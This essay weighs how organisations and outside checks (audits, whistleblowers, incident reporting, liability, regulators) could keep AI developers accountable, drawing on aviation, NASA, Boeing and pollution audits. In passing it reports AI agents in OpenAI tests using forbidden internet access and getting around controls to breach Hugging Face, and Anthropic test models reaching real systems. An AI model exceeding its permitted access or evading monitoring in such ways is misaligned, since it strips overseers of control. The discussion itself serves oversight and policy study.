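Some organisations do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying several of these high-reliability organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. On a carrier, officers give orders by rank in routine work, but in a dangerous moment whoever knows most decides, and a junior sailor can stop a landing. In one often-told case, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck. The crew sent the ship's aircraft to land elsewhere while they searched for it, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation.

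The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that culture could do so much. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex, so that faults combine in unforeseen ways, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact.

Perrow's theory only partly fits AI testing. Agents in OpenAI's separate tests used a message board that no designer had planned, which is a complex interaction. But weeks passed between the first sighting and the breach, and OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time. Perrow classed research firms as complex but loosely coupled, which leaves people time to step in. Agents that control weapons or defend networks at machine speed would leave them much less time.

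The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views on the safety record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons had never exploded by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists, but Sagan found a long list of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm was a safety device, but at a base in Wisconsin it rang the wrong bell and sent pilots running to aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan also found that military units, which had reasons to protect their reputations, often concealed or explained away errors instead of learning from them.

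Sagan's point about interests is the more serious one for AI misuse. Carrier crews all strongly want to avoid crashes because they would be the ones killed. Staff at a benefits agency or an AI developer may gain from conduct that harms other people, and a culture of vigilance about accidents won't necessarily protect those people. The carrier research also selected successes, whereas studies of disasters select failures, so it shows what some reliable organisations do but not how many unreliable ones do the same.

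### Whether compliance programmes change conduct

Most large companies already have a code of ethics. Enron had a 64-page code when it committed accounting fraud. Studies disagree about whether codes work. Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 studies in 2008. About a third found that codes improved conduct, another third found no significant effect, and most of the rest found weak or mixed effects.

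Enforcing a code of conduct seems to matter more than having one. In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined three decades of research on unethical choices at work. Having a code made no detectable difference once they took other factors into account, while enforcing one did. An earlier survey of six large American companies by Treviño and colleagues found more misconduct where employees thought the ethics programme existed to protect top managers from blame. That cynicism could lead to misconduct, but it could also result from seeing misconduct go unpunished.

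Research on offences is less encouraging than research on attitudes. A 2002 study of workplace safety led by Marie McKendall found no sign that ethics programmes reduced violations. Another of her studies, on environmental violations, found that ethical climate alone had little effect.

American sentencing rules help explain why ineffective compliance programmes survive. Since 1991 they have allowed courts to reduce a company's fine if it had an effective compliance programme before it offended. If a company expects a $5 million programme to reduce its fines by $10 million, the programme is worth paying for even if it prevents nothing. Courts are supposed to reward only effective programmes, but a judge can more easily check whether a company trained its staff than whether the training had any effect.

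Like ethics codes, developers' safety policies can go unenforced. Sharma proposes that companies set penalties in advance for managers who bypass a safeguard. Whether a company has ever imposed such a penalty would be better evidence of enforcement than the length of its policy.

### Columbia and the reforms after Challenger

NASA is a good test of whether internal reforms last, because it rebuilt its safety organisation after one disaster and then had another. After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, it created a safety office at headquarters, outside the shuttle programme. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers treated it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The engineers had to show there was a danger before anyone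 would act, as engineers had on the eve of the *Challenger* launch. *Columbia* broke apart on its return, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". In *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this claim "did not reflect reality". Safety staff had frequently accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do the analysis. They attended the meetings about the foam strike but said little.

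NASA's safety office still existed in 2003, but it was only partly independent, because the shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work and the office could not do detailed analyses of its own. An AI developer would have the same weakness if its safety team reported to the board but had to ask product managers for computing time.

The board had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years, according to Warwick, and recommended an independent engineering authority. It also predicted in its *Report Volume I* that the changes it recommended would be "internally resisted". BTW Media reports that NASA met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations it was supposed to complete before flying again. On the next flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank, and NASA stopped flying for a further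 redesign.

The flight record cannot show whether either set of reforms worked. NASA lost one shuttle in its first 25 flights and one in the next 88, which could reflect some improvement or just luck. It then flew 22 more flights without a loss before retiring the shuttle in 2011, but the chance of that would have been 78 percent even if the risk had stayed at one in 88 per flight.

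## Checks from outside: audits, whistleblowers, reporting and liability

NASA's safety office was weak partly because the shuttle programme paid for much of its work. Outside auditors often have the same problem, since the company they audit usually chooses and pays them.

### Auditors that companies do not choose

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state's pollution control board. A factory could shop around for a favourable report. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the area, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

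Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years and left the rest under the old rules. Under the new system, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the system also paid auditors more for more accurate readings.

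Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* notes that auditors reported 7 percent of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more accurate under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

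Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut it most, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for them. Accurate audits would have achieved much less if the board had lacked the power to punish. The extra auditing cost only about $580 per plant per year.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much each contributed. An AI regulator that copied only the central fund might not get the same benefit. To copy the whole system, it would charge developers a fee, assign evaluators itself and pay a second team to repeat some of the evaluators' work. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models, so the regulator would have few to choose from when assigning them at random.

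Measurement is a bigger obstacle for AI audits than for smoke audits, because engineers agree on how to measure smoke. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI developers is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. That is a good objection to auditing claims about a model's intentions, but much organisational misuse is easier to check. An auditor needs no new science to find out who used a model with reduced safeguards, whether an exception has expired and whether a manager answered an objection.

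### Boeing employees working for the regulator

The two 737 MAX crashes show what can go wrong when a company's own staff carry out checks for the regulator, as Boeing's did for the FAA. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and chose to modify the 737 because designing a new aircraft would have taken longer and required airlines to pay for simulator training. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. As Barkett and colleagues recount, the software was meant only for rare situations, but Boeing later gave it more control over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data led to the crashes, which killed 346 people.

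The Boeing employees who did this work for the FAA had a regulator's authority but depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. In a 2016 survey of these employees, which congressional investigators later obtained, about four in ten said they had perceived undue pressure.

Barkett and colleagues conclude from the Boeing case that industry self-regulation is structurally insufficient. The conclusion is reasonable, but the case alone does not prove it, because the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer. Boeing also had to meet standards written by the FAA, which could ground its aircraft. AI developers mostly write their own standards, so their self-assessment is subject to less outside control than Boeing's was.

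Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who can get access without a developer's cooperation, take no money from the developer and can publish what they find. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents independently of the FAA and publishes its findings in full. Because the board mainly investigates after something has gone wrong, an AI equivalent would only supplement regular audits.

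### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The evaluation group METR has reviewed Anthropic several times in 2026, and the terms have improved. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated AI research. In September, METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could edit the published summary.

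METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

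This is to Anthropic's credit, but it does not show that the veto was harmless. If the company had blocked a harsher review, outsiders might never have known about it. Evaluators who want to be invited back may also soften a review before anyone asks them to.

METR had much wider access for the two documents it published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR was at least able to disclose that its conclusions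 depended on redacted material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

Anthropic has also let METR work inside the company. According to Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks.

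Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Judged by the standard of the Gujarat experiment, not paying the evaluator solves only part of the problem, because Anthropic still chooses who evaluates it.

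Yet even a dependent evaluator can help expose gaps in a company's own checks. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records for cases in which its models had reached real systems, and missed one of the four. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff came across the missing records while assembling material METR had requested, before METR could have read them. The company then widened its search to 481 million records.

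None of these reviews set out to determine whether Anthropic's leaders or government customers could misuse its models. An audit for that purpose would need access logs, contracts and records of exceptions, and would have to allow for the possibility that the company is lying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. METR's October review relied only on what the company had written about itself, so it could not have caught a developer that behaved like Volkswagen.

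### Who exposes wrongdoing

Auditors expose a minority of corporate frauds. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent, and the media and regulators of particular industries exposed 13 percent each. Auditors exposed 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, exposed 7 percent.

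Employees came forward more often when they could gain from it. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive up to 30 percent of the money recovered. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

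Of the employees who reported a fraud and whose names became known, 82 percent said they had been fired, resigned under pressure or lost important responsibilities. The study could not count employees who knew about a fraud and kept quiet after seeing what happened to others.

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI developers' employees is legal. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter and asked for a right to warn the public. A month earlier, journalists had revealed that former OpenAI employees could lose their shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the threat.

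Lawmakers have since started to fill the gap.

| Law | Status | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal bill) | Introduced in May 2025; would lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
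| EU whistleblower directive | Expressly covers the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, among others | Breaches of the EU laws it lists |

California's protection is narrow for this threat model. An engineer who noticed that an executive was using an unreleased model without logging might not work on safety, and so might not be covered. The Act also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If a developer knowingly helped the police track journalists, the harm would probably fall below that threshold, however many journalists were tracked. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but it would not help if the tracking were legal.

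The federal bill would protect more people and cover dangers that are not illegal. But employees would still have to guess whether a court would consider a danger substantial and specific. Those who guess wrong could lose their jobs and have no legal protection, so a confidential adviser outside the company might be as useful as the law.

### Reporting near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the hill. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

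The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. People now file more than 100,000 reports a year, which shows they trust the system, though nobody knows how many accidents it has prevented.

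A similar system would suit honest errors by AI developers, such as the misconfiguration that left Anthropic's test models connected to the internet. It would do little about deliberate misuse, because the aviation waiver rightly excludes crimes and deliberate violations and so gives the people responsible no reason to report them. A bystander could still report a colleague, but would need protection from the employer more than from the regulator.

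California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

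The most serious incident so far was the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A Lawfare analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluded that arguably none of the new state laws required OpenAI to report it (cited in Slabe, 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*).

The wording of SB 53 explains why. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, none of which occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did get around controls, during a test designed to measure hacking. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether their behaviour showed a materially higher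 catastrophic risk.

Requiring an injury makes sense in a compensation law, but not in one meant to give early warning. United's near miss in 1974 would not have been reportable under such a rule. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is better in this respect because it sets a five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt.

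A clearer definition would still not settle when an organisation counts as having discovered an incident. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using forbidden internet access. If a law had required a report within 15 days of that observation, the deadline would have passed in mid-June, about a month before the breach. Developers would prefer the reporting period to start when senior staff understand what has happened, but that would reward organisations for keeping bad news from senior staff.

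In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create national rules. Slabe says it includes transparency reports, incident reporting and independent audits. The audits could make the reporting rules more effective, since an auditor who reads a developer's logs can check whether the developer left anything out of its reports.

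### Do penalties deter companies?

The criminologist Sally Simpson and colleagues systematically reviewed the evidence on reducing corporate crime in 2014, and Natalie Schell-Busey, Simpson and others published a further analysis in 2016. Neither found that new laws or punishments reliably reduced offending by themselves. Combinations of measures, such as inspections alongside penalties and advice, had a more consistent effect. The underlying studies differ widely in quality and in what they count as an offence, so the reviews are better evidence against relying on a single remedy than for any particular combination.

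In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for one of their funders, the Gujarat researchers also describe a test of more frequent government inspections. A random half of a larger group of plants received about 3.1 inspections a year, compared with 1.4 for the others. The board cited the more frequently inspected plants for over twice as many violations but did not impose significantly more of the expensive penalties. Pollution fell by an estimated 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

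This fits the reviews, since the extra inspections rarely led to anything costly. Inspections may still be useful, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.26 standard deviations to a rise of 0.06, so the effect could have been as large as that of the better audits.

Victims can also sue. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner liable for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. The receiver would have been cheap compared with the cargo. The principle is useful against normalisation across a whole industry, because a court need not excuse a developer for relaxing a safeguard just because every other developer has done the same.

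Negligence suits can't solve the problem of harm that exceeds a company's assets. The nuclear industry has the same problem, and US law caps its liability for an accident. Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap limits what victims can collect but not the damage. They also note that the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. A victim of misuse also needs to know who was responsible, which is often hard to find out when a developer built the model and somebody else used it in secret.

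### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes a new corporate crime, modelled on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, which was created in 2023. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by law, and that the company had developed and deployed it. Deployment would include internal use. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

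The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat the conduct of a company's AI system as the company's own, much as courts treat an employee's. The main attraction is that prosecutors would not have to find a person with a guilty mind. When AI agents break into another company's servers without instructions, there may be no person who intended it, and a model is not a legal person. Slabe objects that this approach ignores how careful the company was, and that courts would still have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harm that may be hard to prove.

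Shifting the burden of proof could also make smaller fines effective, because punishment would be more likely. In the earlier example of a company that skips safety tests, raising the chance of punishment from one in three to two in three would cut the fine needed to deter it from $150 million to $75 million.

Companies would respond to such a law partly with paperwork, since a compliance programme can look good in court even if it changes little. A developer that loosened its own safety policy and then followed it could present that as reasonable care. The tugboat principle would help a prosecutor, but only if the court had independent experts who could explain what better care would have involved, and many of the people with that knowledge work for the leading developers.

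Some would object that the proposal is too harsh, because making the accused prove its innocence is a serious step in criminal law. It is less serious for a company that holds nearly all the evidence and can't go to prison. Others would object that the proposal is too lenient. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants developers to pay for certain harms regardless of how careful they were. Slabe is sympathetic to that in civil cases, but thinks that convicting a careful company of a crime would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries and discourage useful work.

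A more serious gap for organisational misuse is that the defendant must have both developed and deployed the system. A benefits agency or police force that rents a model has not developed it, so it could not be guilty. Responsibility can also be split within a single incident. An outside partner built the tests in which Anthropic's models reached real systems. Lemieux and Abouzeid assign responsibility for prevention to evaluation partners, operators and platforms as well as developers, but they distinguish this from legal blame. The offence would work better if it covered anyone who controlled the system's use, with precautions judged by how much control they had.

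Slabe accepts that such offences rarely lead to convictions but hopes they would still change companies' behaviour. The deterrence reviews suggest this is optimistic unless audits and inspections make detection likely.

### When regulators side with the industry

Each of these checks relies on a regulator or prosecutor who wants to use it. Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It rarely requires bribery. A regulator that depends on companies for information, and whose staff hope to work for them later, may start to see problems as the companies do.

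Embedding officials in a company can speed up regulatory capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. His 2009 report found that staff were too deferential to the banks, and one interviewee said capture had set in within three weeks on the job. This makes Amodei's comparison of embedded AI evaluators to bank supervisors less reassuring than he may have intended. Rotating evaluators between companies and having colleagues outside the company check their conclusions would help.

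Researchers led by Trinity College Dublin have tried to document capture by AI companies. They identified 27 patterns and found 249 instances in 100 articles published around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trinity research warns of Big AI's threat to rule of law* (2026). The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common.

Counting such claims shows how companies and their allies argue, but a company may honestly say that a regulation stifles innovation, since some regulation does. To show capture, researchers would have to establish that industry pressure made a rule worse for the public. The articles also came from times when lobbying was likely to be in the news, so they cannot show how common lobbying is at other times.

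Companies can influence regulation more directly by drafting laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (October 2026) discussed a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted as a variation on the FRONTIER Act. He judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but was not sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Companies have a right to propose laws, and Anthropic knows things that legislators don't. But overriding state law carries a risk, because a single national regulator is easier to capture than fifty states.

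### Checking a government that is also the customer

A regulator has a further conflict of interest if its government buys the product. A defence ministry that wants a model without restrictions will not welcome an audit that delays delivery. An agency that tests models for one ministry would need strong legal protection to publish an unwelcome result if another ministry were the largest customer for those models.

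Several of the checks described above stop working in that situation. The False Claims Act rewards people who expose fraud against the government, so it might apply if a developer lied to the Pentagon about its model. It offers nothing to an employee who reports that the two are breaking the law together. The government can also ask a court to dismiss a whistleblower's suit under the Act. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Staff who reveal a classified programme to the press may face prosecution.

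Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, have access to secrets, and their reports were among the most informative on surveillance after 2001. But the president can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them.

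Legislatures can demand documents, cut off money and change the law. A Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies in the 1970s led to the surveillance law that the NSA later broke. Such investigations are most likely when the government's opponents control a chamber, and legislators can ask only about programmes they have reason to suspect. Suppliers may know about other programmes, but they have less reason to object since the Pentagon penalised Anthropic.

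Courts are harder for a government to replace or punish, but they can act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court voted five to four to reject a challenge to the NSA's surveillance. Because the programme was secret, the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought the case could not prove that anyone had monitored them, and the court did not rule on whether the surveillance was legal. A few months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could sue, and in 2015 an appeals court held that the law did not authorise the bulk collection of those records.

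State governments can also act when the national government will not. Slabe reports that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 under consumer protection law, after 15 states demanded records and tighter controls. States buy AI for their own police forces and benefits agencies, so they have conflicts of interest too, but they have little reason to protect a federal programme. A national law that overrode state laws would remove this check, even if it set stricter rules for developers.

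The 2013 case also suggests a remedy that does not rely on a leak. A legislature could require every agency to notify people that an AI system has selected them for investigation or cut off their benefits, after a delay where secrecy is necessary. Anyone notified could then go to court without having to guess what the agency had done.
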